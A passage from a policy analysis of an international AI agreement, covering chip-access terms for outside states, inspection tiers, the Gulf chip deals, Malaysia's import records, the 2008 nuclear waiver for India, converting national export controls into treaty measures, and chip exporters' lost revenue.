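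The ozone exception avoided most of this problem because a non-party had to meet every limit that bound the parties. Its burden was about the same outside the treaty as inside, so it had little to lose by signing. Members of an AI agreement can likewise require outside states to obey the cap on training. If members require only inspections and security, they need to give those states less access to chips than a member would get (in this example, less than 70 percent of full access).

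### What an access agreement should contain

**Volume limits.** Members can set a fixed number of chips or tie the number to their own purchases. The US licensing policy for certain chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 percent of the amount shipped to US customers. If US customers have received 400,000 of a particular chip, China and Macau can receive up to 200,000. Tying the limit to US purchases protects American buyers from shortages, but it lets the other country's computing power grow as fast as American demand does. A fixed limit based on the training cap contains that growth better.

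**Security.** Locks, guards and staff checks protect the chips from theft. Network security protects any model weights stored at the site and the records that inspectors rely on.

**Customer checks.** Operators make the same checks on their customers as cloud providers in member states do. Otherwise an outside state could resell its access to a state that members have refused.

**Inspection and reporting.** The operator reports each chip's serial number and location, and inspectors visit to check the list against the machines. They also need to see broken chips before anyone throws them away, because an operator could sell working chips and report them as broken. If 3 percent of a fleet of 50,000 chips fails each year, 1,500 leave the inventory, about twice as many as it takes to cross the US limit on cloud access.

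**Re-export.** The host government passes a law that requires a permit before any listed chip leaves the country, and customs officers enforce it. The government also agrees to apply the members' restrictions to other outside states, as under the ozone exception.

The terms that set out the consequences of a breach are the hardest to write because the chips are already in another country. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatens blacklisting and temporary export bans for foreign companies and individuals that help others evade its controls. The rule also requires exporters to warn some recipients that they need permission before changing to a restricted use, as National Law Review explains. These measures may deter a company that wants more chips, but they don't recover the chips it already has.

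Before delivering chips, members can prepare for the possibility that the recipient will break the agreed safeguards. They could lease the chips, so that keeping them after the lease ends would be an open seizure of foreign property. They could also require that a company from a member state run the data centre, so that its staff could shut the machines down. Both arrangements can fail if the host government sends in the police. Chips that stop working without regular approval would be a stronger safeguard, once manufacturers can make them reliably.

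Delivering chips in instalments limits how many a state can keep if it breaks the agreement. Suppose members plan to send 10,000 chips in the first year, 25,000 in the second and 62,500 in the third. A state that expels the inspectors after the first year keeps about 10 percent of the planned total and forfeits the rest. After the third year, members have no chips left to withhold, so an access agreement should always have another delivery scheduled.

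### Stricter terms for larger purchases

A university that wants 50 chips should not have to host resident inspectors. The sample table below sets stricter terms for buyers who could reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations sooner, assuming their chips run at 40 percent of peak speed. Each row also includes the terms in the rows above it.

| H100-equivalents held by related companies | Time to reach 10^27 operations | Terms added |
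|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 80 years or more | Seller records the buyer, its parent company and the site; no resale without permission |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 8 to 80 years | Serial numbers in a registry; yearly count by inspectors; basic security; customer checks |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 10 months to 8 years | Cameras and unannounced visits; quarterly reports; monitoring of large training runs; delivery in instalments |
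| More than 100,000 | Less than 10 months | Agreement with the host government; resident inspectors; leased chips or an operator from a member state |

A government's own duties, such as controlling re-exports and guaranteeing inspectors entry, should depend on the total number of chips in the country, because company totals alone don't show how many chips the government could take over. If 100 unrelated companies in one country each buy 1,000 chips, all of them stay on the lowest step, but their government could seize the chips and assemble a fleet of 100,000.

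Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations, the steps would begin at 1, 10 and 100 chips instead of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, so even a standard eight-chip server would need inspection. Easy terms for small buyers are therefore practical only in an agreement with a high cap.

### Validated companies under the Diffusion Rule

Under the Diffusion Rule, an agreement with a country's government could double that country's allowance of 50,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre company could also become a validated end user, and then no longer needed a licence for each shipment.

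Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes two kinds of validation. Companies from the United States and certain partner countries could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside arms-embargoed countries. Companies from other countries not under an arms embargo could apply for national status, which covered specified locations. A company with national status could have bought about 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the basic allowance for its whole country.

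A well-run company could therefore receive far more chips than it would have on its government's promises alone. That is sensible if the main danger is theft or resale, which a careful company can prevent. But a company can't stop its government from expelling inspectors or seizing the chips, so for this many chips, members need commitments from both the company and its government.

The security duties for validated companies were due to begin on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Trump administration abandoned the rule before then, and Holland & Knight confirms that BIS removed the programme in November. A drafter can borrow from the programme's terms, but there is no record of companies complying with them.

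### The Gulf agreements

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to cooperate on AI in May 2025. The United States first approved chips for American companies working in the UAE, including Microsoft and Oracle. In November 2025 it also approved sales to G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, as NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports. If a GB300 has at least the total processing performance of a B200, each company's chips would equal about 80,000 H100s, which could reach 10^27 operations in about a year.

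The Commerce Department made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It did not publish them, and people familiar with the deals would not describe them to reporters. G42 had publicly promised to stop buying Chinese equipment and to sell its Chinese investments, and Humain had publicly promised not to buy from Huawei. Such promises may reduce the risk of espionage, but they don't show who uses the chips or for what.

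The deals' chip licences also required the two countries to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. In a treaty, such a condition would make access more expensive without giving inspectors any more information. It would also benefit the member selling the chips, so other members might doubt that member's judgement of the buyer's safeguards.

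In July 2026 BIS went further and let some recipients in the UAE import advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names three groups:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies or contractors.
- Certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries. The eight are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026).
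- Two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027. To keep their status after that, they have to become American companies or apply for approval.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or BIS approval as a recipient. BIS decides on approval case by case, based on the applicant's ability to comply, its record, and US security and foreign policy interests. BIS kept this arrangement in its November rule. BIS had said in July that it would keep enforcing a licence requirement in the UAE, although Holland & Knight calls the requirement new.

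Approved companies are still subject to US controls on particular uses. Since November these have included the limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, so G42 would still need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer. This feature is worth copying because it lets members simplify deliveries without giving up control over use.

The reasons for approval are less suitable for a treaty. BIS cites the UAE's export controls and the American export officer stationed there, but also its help in a recent US military operation and its investments in the United States, so another country could improve its inspections and still not qualify. Letting G42 keep its status by becoming an American company would also reward something other than safeguards, since the chips would stay in the same buildings under the same guards.

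Little is publicly known about compliance. BIS says it works closely with UAE authorities to prevent diversion, but its explanation of the July rule gives no inspection results. G42 went from its first approved purchase to licence-free access in about eight months, and the public cannot tell what it had to prove. A treaty body should publish at least the number of chips delivered and the number that inspectors found, so that other outside states know what standard they have to meet.

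### The March 2026 draft and the AI exports programme

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered applying the Gulf approach to the whole world. A draft rule would have required American approval for nearly all exports of advanced AI chips, with terms that depended on size. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* describes three levels:

- Up to 1,000 GB300s, a simplified review.
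- Above that, clearance before applying for a licence, with disclosure of business activities and possible visits by US inspectors.
- At 200,000 GB300s run by one company in one country, an agreement between governments that included security assurances and investment in American AI infrastructure.

CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* gives somewhat different terms, based on a draft document seen by Reuters. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. Orders of 200,000 or more might have required either investment or security guarantees.

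This is the closest any government has come to offering graduated terms, but the top level started very high. A cluster of 200,000 GB300s has about as much computing power as 456,000 H100s and could perform 10^27 operations in about nine weeks. The threshold also applied separately to each company in each country, so two companies with 150,000 chips each could have stayed below it.

The department sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March, so no buyer ever had to comply with it. An administration official said only that all discussions had been preliminary. A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine AI leadership with national security. *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the department had already promised not to return to the Diffusion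 Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous". A global licensing system would have been open to some of the same criticism.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes sales of American AI abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The Commerce Department selects some packages for government support, which can include loans and diplomatic help. The companies still have to follow export controls, and the buyer's government has to comply with the terms of any licence, but Trump's order does not ask that government to limit its AI development or admit inspectors. Members of an AI agreement could use similar loans to help poorer states pay for safeguards such as secure data centres and inspections.

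### Malaysia's missing records

A government may be willing to cooperate but lack the information it needs. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips into his country. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

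Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American ones. Data centres don't have to reveal their customers. According to industry estimates reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The permit rule lets officials stop exporters who apply, but if they don't know how many chips were imported, they can't tell whether any are missing.

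Malaysia's planned disclosure law would require data centres to report their location, operator, large customers, chips and electricity use. The only chips they would have to declare are those under US export controls, Johari said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, but existing operators have only until mid-February to get US licences for large Chinese customers. Malaysian officials were still collecting details of those customers in late November.

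Electricity figures are a weak check on the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and that neither always draws its full rating. If the chips in a data centre draw 7 megawatts at full power, they could be 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, and the B200s would have about 60 percent more computing power. Inspectors need to count the chips and check their serial numbers. Johari did not say whether the law would provide for either.

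An analyst quoted by The Straits Times says that an operator that only provides the building and electricity may know little about who uses its tenants' machines, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. A disclosure law has to override those agreements while protecting the information from competitors.

Supplier states should also have to share what they know with host governments. American exporters already report some of these shipments to Washington every month, but Singapore complained in November that it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States during its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. An access agreement should require supplier states to send sales records to the host government at the time of delivery, so that its customs officers can look for the same chips.

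Malaysia has promised to comply with the US rules and to tell data centres not to serve blacklisted companies. It was still checking Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary in late November. An access agreement with a state in this position should start with a complete count of the chips it has, and further deliveries should follow once inspectors have confirmed the count.

### The nuclear waiver for India

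The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose member states export nuclear technology, made an exception for India in 2008 that shows what can go wrong. Since 1992 members had generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to states that did not accept full-scope safeguards, or international inspection of all their nuclear material. India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but the waiver let members supply it even though it kept its weapons programme outside inspection.

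In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, place the civilian ones under inspection, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, and tighten its export controls. It did much of this. By the end of 2014 it had placed the 14 promised power reactors under inspection and brought into force an agreement that gave inspectors wider access. It has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

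The main objection is that imported fuel for the inspected reactors let India save its own uranium, which it could use for weapons if it chose. Its reactors had been short of uranium before the waiver. Critics were already making this argument then, and inspections could not settle it, because inspectors have no access to the military programme. Imported AI chips, like rented ones, could similarly free a state's older, unmonitored chips for dangerous training.

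The remedy is to supply new chips only if the state accepts inspection of every large cluster in the country, including those it already has. Full-scope safeguards cover a country's nuclear material in the same way. The Gulf agreements, as far as their terms are public, concentrate on the chips that the United States supplies. Belfield's certification scheme could require the broader inspection, as long as the agency judged the whole country.

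The waiver probably did little to change India's decision about the NPT. The treaty recognizes only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India would have had to give up its weapons to join. The waiver may have affected other states more. Pakistan asked for similar treatment, and China agreed to supply it with two more reactors, arguing that an earlier deal covered them. Both might have happened anyway, but the waiver made it harder for the NSG to insist that only states under full inspection could buy.

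The NSG also left the consequences of a breach vague. Some members wanted supplies to end automatically if India tested another nuclear weapon. The final text provides for consultations instead, although US law requires the US government to stop its own cooperation. By the time of a breach, companies in several supplier states would have contracts to protect, and their governments would have reasons to keep selling. An AI access agreement should list the events that stop deliveries, such as missing chips or a refused inspection, and make the stop automatic. Members would then have to vote to resume deliveries, so a single exporter with a large contract could not keep them going by blocking a decision.

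## Turning national export controls into agreement measures

The members of an AI agreement could base their trade restrictions on existing export controls. The United States already licenses exports of AI chips, and the Netherlands and Japan license exports of the machines that make them. Belfield would turn these controls into his Secure Chips Agreement, and he argues that strengthening them now keeps that option open. But governments could also relabel the old controls as treaty measures without changing them, in which case a restricted state would gain nothing by joining.

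### Five tests

A national control has become a treaty measure if all of these statements are true:

- The restriction covers states because they have not joined, and no regulation names particular rivals.
- It serves the agreement's own aim, such as enforcing a cap on training runs.
- The parties decide together what to restrict.
- The exporting states obey the same limits, and admit the same inspectors, as the states they want to attract.
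- The restriction ends when a state joins and complies.

A control can fail every test and still be sensible security policy, because the tests only establish whether joining the agreement would make a difference to a restricted state. If the old controls still apply to a state after it joins, its access as a member (m) is no better than its access outside (s), and even a very mild agreement leaves it worse off.

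The table applies the tests to Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol and to four existing arrangements, two of which have not been mentioned yet. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates national export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that cooperate on AI supply chains, and ten of them signed its San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026.

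| Measure | Target | Purpose | Who decides | Exporters' own duties | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, Article 4 | Non-parties | Protecting the ozone layer | The parties | Phasing out the same chemicals | Joining, or complying without joining |
| US controls on arms-embargoed countries | Named countries | US security and foreign policy | US government | None on AI development | A US decision |
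| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | Most foreign buyers, in practice mainly China | National security | Each government | None on AI development | A national decision |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No particular state | Restraint in sales of arms and sensitive goods | Members agree the lists; each issues its own licences | The same export lists | Nothing in the arrangement |
| San Francisco Declaration | "Hostile actors" | Economic and national security | Each signatory | No specific duties | It creates no restriction |

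### US controls on arms-embargoed countries

The US chip rules rely on a list of arms-embargoed countries that has nothing to do with AI. Some countries are on the list because of United Nations embargoes, and China is there because Congress suspended arms exports to it after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A president can end that suspension by reporting to Congress that China has made progress on political reform, or that ending it is in the US national interest. A president could cite an AI agreement as such an interest, but the law would not require it.

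The US Bureau of Industry and Security could convert the chip controls by replacing their reference to arms-embargoed countries with a list of states outside the AI agreement. China could then leave the list by joining the agreement, without the United States having to sell it weapons. A friendly country such as Switzerland would be on the list until it joined.

The US test of where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters is worth keeping. Without it, a Chinese company could set up a Malaysian subsidiary to buy chips if Malaysia joined the agreement and China did not.

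The largest gap between national export controls and agreement measures is in the exporter's own duties. The United States has accepted no cap on training runs and no foreign inspectors, and it would have to accept both before it could present its chip controls as a way of enforcing them on other states.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines

The Japanese and Dutch export controls do not formally single out China. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, with a simpler procedure for 42 friendly destinations. Since September 2023 the Netherlands has required licences to export certain advanced lithography machines outside the European Union, and it later added older lithography models and some measuring and inspection equipment. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines already needed a licence, and the Dutch government has not let ASML ship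 them to China.

These rules would be easier to convert than the American ones. Japan could replace its list of 42 friendly destinations with a list of the parties to the agreement. The Netherlands could keep its licence requirement and tell officials to presume approval for parties and denial for everyone else. Under MIRI's drafts, however, officials would still decide on machines case by case, even for exports between parties.

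The purpose of the controls would have to change too. Dutch ministers have given three aims for their export control policy: keeping Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoiding long-term dependence on other countries, and preserving the Dutch lead in technology. A state asked to accept limits on its AI companies could fairly object to a control that also protects a competitor's lead.

Joint decisions would meet the most resistance. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government rejected the MATCH Act, a US bill that gives allies a 150-day ultimatum to tighten their controls. The government called export control a national prerogative and said it preferred to judge sales case by case. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November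 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He warned that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China.

A treaty body in which the Netherlands had a vote would address the Dutch complaint about being dictated to, but not the claim that licensing is a national matter. IO+ also notes that Nvidia is still selling to China, so Washington is asking a Dutch company to give up customers that an American company keeps. A treaty that held every exporter to the same rule would remove that grievance.

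The Dutch government could not transfer these powers alone. Trade policy belongs largely to the European Union, which would probably have to join the agreement alongside its member states, as it did with the Montreal Protocol. The European Commission set a modest precedent in AI in June, when it signed Pax Silica's founding declaration for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

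### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Russia, but not China. Members agree on lists of controlled goods by consensus, and each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. The founding document provides that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

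Members apply the lists to sales among themselves as well as to outsiders, so joining does not entitle a state to anything on them. Russia is the clearest example. The Western allies controlled sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which they closed in 1994. Russia became a founding member of Wassenaar, which coordinates the national controls, in 1996, but US rules that year still required a licence to sell powerful computers to Russian buyers, though not to buyers in Western Europe or Japan.

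The need for consensus has also made the lists hard to update, especially since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 several members acted outside the arrangement to introduce matching controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology. The United States waived its licence requirement for exports of an item to countries that had adopted equivalent controls on it. This exemption is a useful model because countries gained access by adopting a rule. However, it was meant for allies, and the rule covered only exports. A treaty would offer the exemption to any state that adopted both the export controls and the limits on AI.

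### What the ten Pax Silica states signed

When Pax Silica began in December 2025, the US State Department said it was not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries in the group, plus the European Union and Taiwan. He notes criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

The San Francisco Declaration has fewer signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The full text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). It names no country as a threat. It defines sensitive technologies as goods, software, knowledge and means of production that are essential to AI supply chains and that meet either of two conditions:

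- Their theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants.
- Their "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could seriously endanger the participants' economic or national security.

The declaration does not define a hostile actor, so each signatory can apply the term to anyone it likes. A state could refuse to sign without being hostile, and a company from a signatory state could be hostile. The condition on misuse is closer to what an AI agreement needs because it depends on what someone does with the technology, but the declaration sets no limit on AI systems by which to judge misuse.

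In the declaration, the signatories "affirm" that protecting these technologies is a shared endeavour and "declare our common understanding" of what needs protection, but it does not require any of them to refuse a sale, change a law or admit an inspector. They also reaffirm cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government with its own controls. This wording is weaker than the commitment Business Today reports, which is to strengthen safeguards against theft and illicit transfer.

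The declaration provides for working groups without listing them. The State Department's accompanying release proposes five:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

None would license exports. The closest thing to an incentive is in the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, whose signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The declaration includes no criteria for trusted partners and no procedure for becoming one.

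Pax Silica would still be a practical place to start converting national controls, because many of the necessary suppliers already meet there. According to Business Today, Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs it, told reporters that the declaration would help participants reach a common understanding of which technologies are sensitive. They would need that understanding before they could agree on a common control list. The ten signatories include the home countries of the companies that make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, so they cannot withhold the most advanced lithography machines or logic chips without help from the wider group.

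### Steps of conversion

Each party would write the same control list, an annex of chips, memory and machines, into its own law by a fixed date. The parties also need a common list of destinations. Scher and Thiergart describe two kinds, one of countries that may receive the goods and one of countries that may not. A non-party restriction needs the first kind, with the parties on it and everyone else refused by default. If the parties list only forbidden destinations, a buyer can set up a company in an unlisted country and receive chips until somebody notices.

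**A shared licensing body.** In the same proposal, exporters would in effect need a licence from an international authority. CoCom worked roughly this way, since a member needed the agreement of all the others to make an exceptional sale. Under an AI agreement, national officials could still issue the licences, but only for sales the authority had certified. To avoid the veto problem in MIRI's 2025 text, a certificate for selling chips to a complying party could be issued automatically after 30 days unless a majority objected. A sale to a state outside the agreement could require a two-thirds vote.

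**A no-undercutting rule.** Suppose three countries make a certain machine and each independently refuses 80 percent of doubtful buyers. A doubtful buyer that applies to all three has a 49 percent chance that at least one will accept (1 − 0.8³). Members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, consult the state that refused a sale before approving an essentially identical one. An AI agreement could go further and make a refusal binding on all exporters for three years, unless the licensing body lifts it. The rule should treat related buyers as a single buyer.

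**A procedure for lifting restrictions.** The inspectors would report on a new party within a set time. The restriction would lapse 60 days after a favourable report unless the parties voted to keep it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a similar rule to restore penalties. Old UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. An AI agreement would need both rules to prevent a single exporter from blocking relief or a single ally from blocking a penalty.

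The agreement would have to limit separate national controls, or a government could lift a restriction under the treaty and reimpose it under national law. Parties could keep bans on sales to foreign armed forces and weapons makers, but they would have to name the buyers and give reasons that a review panel could examine. A general ban on "military use" would be too broad, because US officials have long argued that China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the military makes most large Chinese buyers suspect. The United States would also have to suspend its foreign direct product rule for sales that the treaty body has approved, because the rule would otherwise let it stop a Korean or Dutch company from delivering.

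The legal defence would also change. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government can defend a security control under the exception for its essential security interests, which gives it wide but not unlimited discretion. The exception for protecting human life would fit a treaty measure against dangerous AI better, but members would have to show that the restriction is necessary and that they treat states with similar safeguards alike.

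### If a member leaves later

Scher and Thiergart find that shared export controls appear difficult to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement. They discuss the problem only briefly and offer no solution. Having few suppliers makes the controls strong while all of them cooperate, but it also means that one supplier's withdrawal can weaken them. In the earlier estimate for 2028, leakage to China rose from 23 to as much as 73 percent if South Korea stayed outside the agreement and sold memory freely. If South Korea joined and later withdrew, the effect could be much the same.

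The supply chain gives some protection against defection. South Korean memory factories run on American, Japanese and Dutch machines, so if South Korea defected, the other members could cut off parts and repairs. A defector could keep producing for a while with the machines and spare parts it had, but delivering parts on a schedule, rather than letting members build up large stocks, would shorten that period. The remaining members would also lose the defector's exports. A 12-month notice of withdrawal, as in MIRI's drafts, would give them time to find other suppliers, as long as the departing state respected it.

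China would be the hardest member to hold in this way, because it has spent years learning to make chips without foreign equipment.

### If China joined and complied

Converting the US controls matters most for China, their main target, and there are good reasons to doubt that Washington would lift them.

An AI agreement would address only some of the reasons for the controls. Belfield describes their main aim as limiting the ability of adversaries, particularly China, to buy or build high-end AI chips. If China obeyed a cap on training runs, American officials would still worry about its use of those chips for weapons design, surveillance and hacking. Some officials might also see no need for an agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that strong export controls and very secure model weights might let the United States govern frontier AI through its own laws, at least in the short term.

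Domestic politics is another reason to doubt that the United States would ever give up its chip controls. Belfield, answering critics of his plan, expects the controls to last for the foreseeable future because both US parties support them. Congress may soon make them harder to lift. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act, one of the chip bills due to go into the annual defence act, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China.

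The United States has broken this kind of promise before. Under a 2015 agreement, it lifted its nuclear-related sanctions on Iran in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had limited its nuclear programme. In 2018 a new president withdrew from the agreement and restored the sanctions, even though inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

The United States sometimes relaxes its controls on China as part of trade deals, as it did with chip design software in 2025. That gives Beijing a reason to wait for the next deal instead of accepting inspections. Policy also depends on who prevails inside the administration. According to Business Today, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opposed a recent crackdown on companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, but President Trump ordered it anyway.

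Let p be the probability, in Beijing's view, that Washington keeps its word. If China has to accept the agreement's limits first, joining pays when

p × (m − s) × V > C

By the earlier estimate, China can meet 39 percent of its demand from outside suppliers and smuggling in 2026. If the agreement's limits (C) cost it 30 percent of the value of full access (V) and members promise full access, China should join only if it thinks the chance of getting that access is above 49 percent. If Washington holds back a fifth of the chips from buyers it suspects of military links, the required chance rises to 73 percent.

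Trading access for compliance in stages would make the promise easier to believe. If China accepted a quarter of the limits and inspections in return for a quarter of the chips, it would risk about 7.5 percent of V before learning whether the United States delivers. The United States would also risk less. A full year's supply for China, 4.6 million H100-equivalents on the earlier estimate, could reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations in under a week, so an American government is unlikely to ship that many before inspectors are in place.

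Congress could write the conditions for lifting the controls into law before China's first stage begins. A later president who wanted to restore the controls would then need a finding by the treaty's inspectors or a new act of Congress. Such a law would be stronger than an executive promise, though Congress could still repeal it.

China also has supplies that members need, especially rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. The agreement could tie chip deliveries to rare earth deliveries, so that either side would immediately lose something by stopping. But an ordinary trade dispute could then disrupt the limits on AI. Business Today reports that the US already accuses China of failing to honour the trade truce that their leaders agreed in late 2025.

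The United States could start with easier cases to build a record of lifting chip controls when states comply. If Malaysia met published standards for tracking chips and the United States then removed it from the five-country licence requirement on schedule, other governments would have one example. China would probably give it limited weight, since Malaysia is not a US military rival.

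## Managing exporters' losses and pressure to relax the rules

Companies that lose sales to a trade restriction have a reason to lobby against it for as long as it lasts. How hard they lobby depends on how much they have lost in sales and how much they could earn if the rules changed.

### What Nvidia, ASML and Micron stand to lose

When the United States tightened its chip controls in late 2023, about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had been coming from China and other restricted places, according to Fortune (2023). Nvidia expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the loss, and it did. The table covers all of Nvidia's products and uses figures from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces part of Nvidia's accounts.

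| Fiscal year, ending in January | Revenue from customers with headquarters in China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in fiscal 2025 despite the controls, partly because the company was selling weaker chips such as the H20. Revenue from China then fell by $5.4 billion, while revenue from everywhere else rose by $90.8 billion, or 86 percent.

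After Washington suddenly required a licence to export the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and orders it could not cancel, equal to about 10 percent of its revenue for the quarter.

Nvidia (2026) reported to the US securities regulator that Chinese customers still supplied $7.9 billion, or 8 percent, of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026. But its shipments of data-centre chips to China made up less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue, so most of the $7.9 billion must have come from other products or from deliveries outside China.

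In the next quarter Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales of Hopper chips to China made up $2.4 billion of this, or 2 percent. Nvidia then stopped those shipments. It expects revenue of $130 billion in the current quarter without any data-centre computing sales to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The expected increase from one quarter to the next is about six times the sales it gave up.

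The November rule on remote access could cost Nvidia more. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule would cut data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. At October's rate of sales, that is 10 to 14 percent. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips. That holds only while demand exceeds supply, and in a slump Nvidia would lose revenue on every order it refused.

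Let L be the share of revenue that an exporter loses, and g the growth in its other sales. Its revenue recovers if

(1 − L) × (1 + g) ≥ 1

This would be much harder for ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, than for Nvidia. It would also be much harder for Micron, a US memory maker, in a bad year.

| Company | Revenue at stake | Share of revenue (L) | Growth needed elsewhere | What happened next |
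|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, fiscal 2025 | All sales to Chinese customers | 19% | 24% | Other sales grew 86% in a year |
| Nvidia, October 2026 quarter | Licensed Hopper chips | 2% | 2% | Nvidia forecasts about 15% in one quarter |
| ASML, 2024 | All sales to China | 36% | 56% | Total sales grew about 16% in 2025 |
| Micron, mid-2023 | About half of its sales to Chinese customers | About 12% | 14% | Total sales grew about 60% in the next fiscal year |

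China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024, as the company filled old orders and Chinese factories bought ahead of further restrictions. An exporter can therefore profit when its customers expect a ban, then face a larger drop in sales when the ban takes effect.

Micron lost business when China barred its chips from critical infrastructure in May 2023, a step that many observers took as retaliation for US controls. A slump in memory prices was already cutting Micron's yearly revenue by half.

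Nvidia can afford to lose its Chinese sales but still has a strong motive to lobby for them. If China had supplied 19 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, as it did in fiscal 2025, those sales would have been worth about $22 billion.

### The reversals on the H20 and H200

US policy on these two chips changed several times in less than two years:

- **April 2025:** Washington required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales to China.
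- **Summer 2025:** The Trump administration reversed the ban, with help from the lobbying of Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Huang agreed to give the US government 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips sold in China, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* recalls.
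- **December 2025:** Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip.
- **January 2026:** BIS began to judge H200 applications one by one. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included checks on buyers and independent testing in the United States. The chips had to enter the country for testing, so they faced a 25 percent import tariff.
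- **November 2026:** Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China without explaining why.

The licences produced little revenue at first. By November 2025 Nvidia had earned about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of the company's accounts. TrendForce reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said geopolitical tensions and Chinese competition had prevented large orders.

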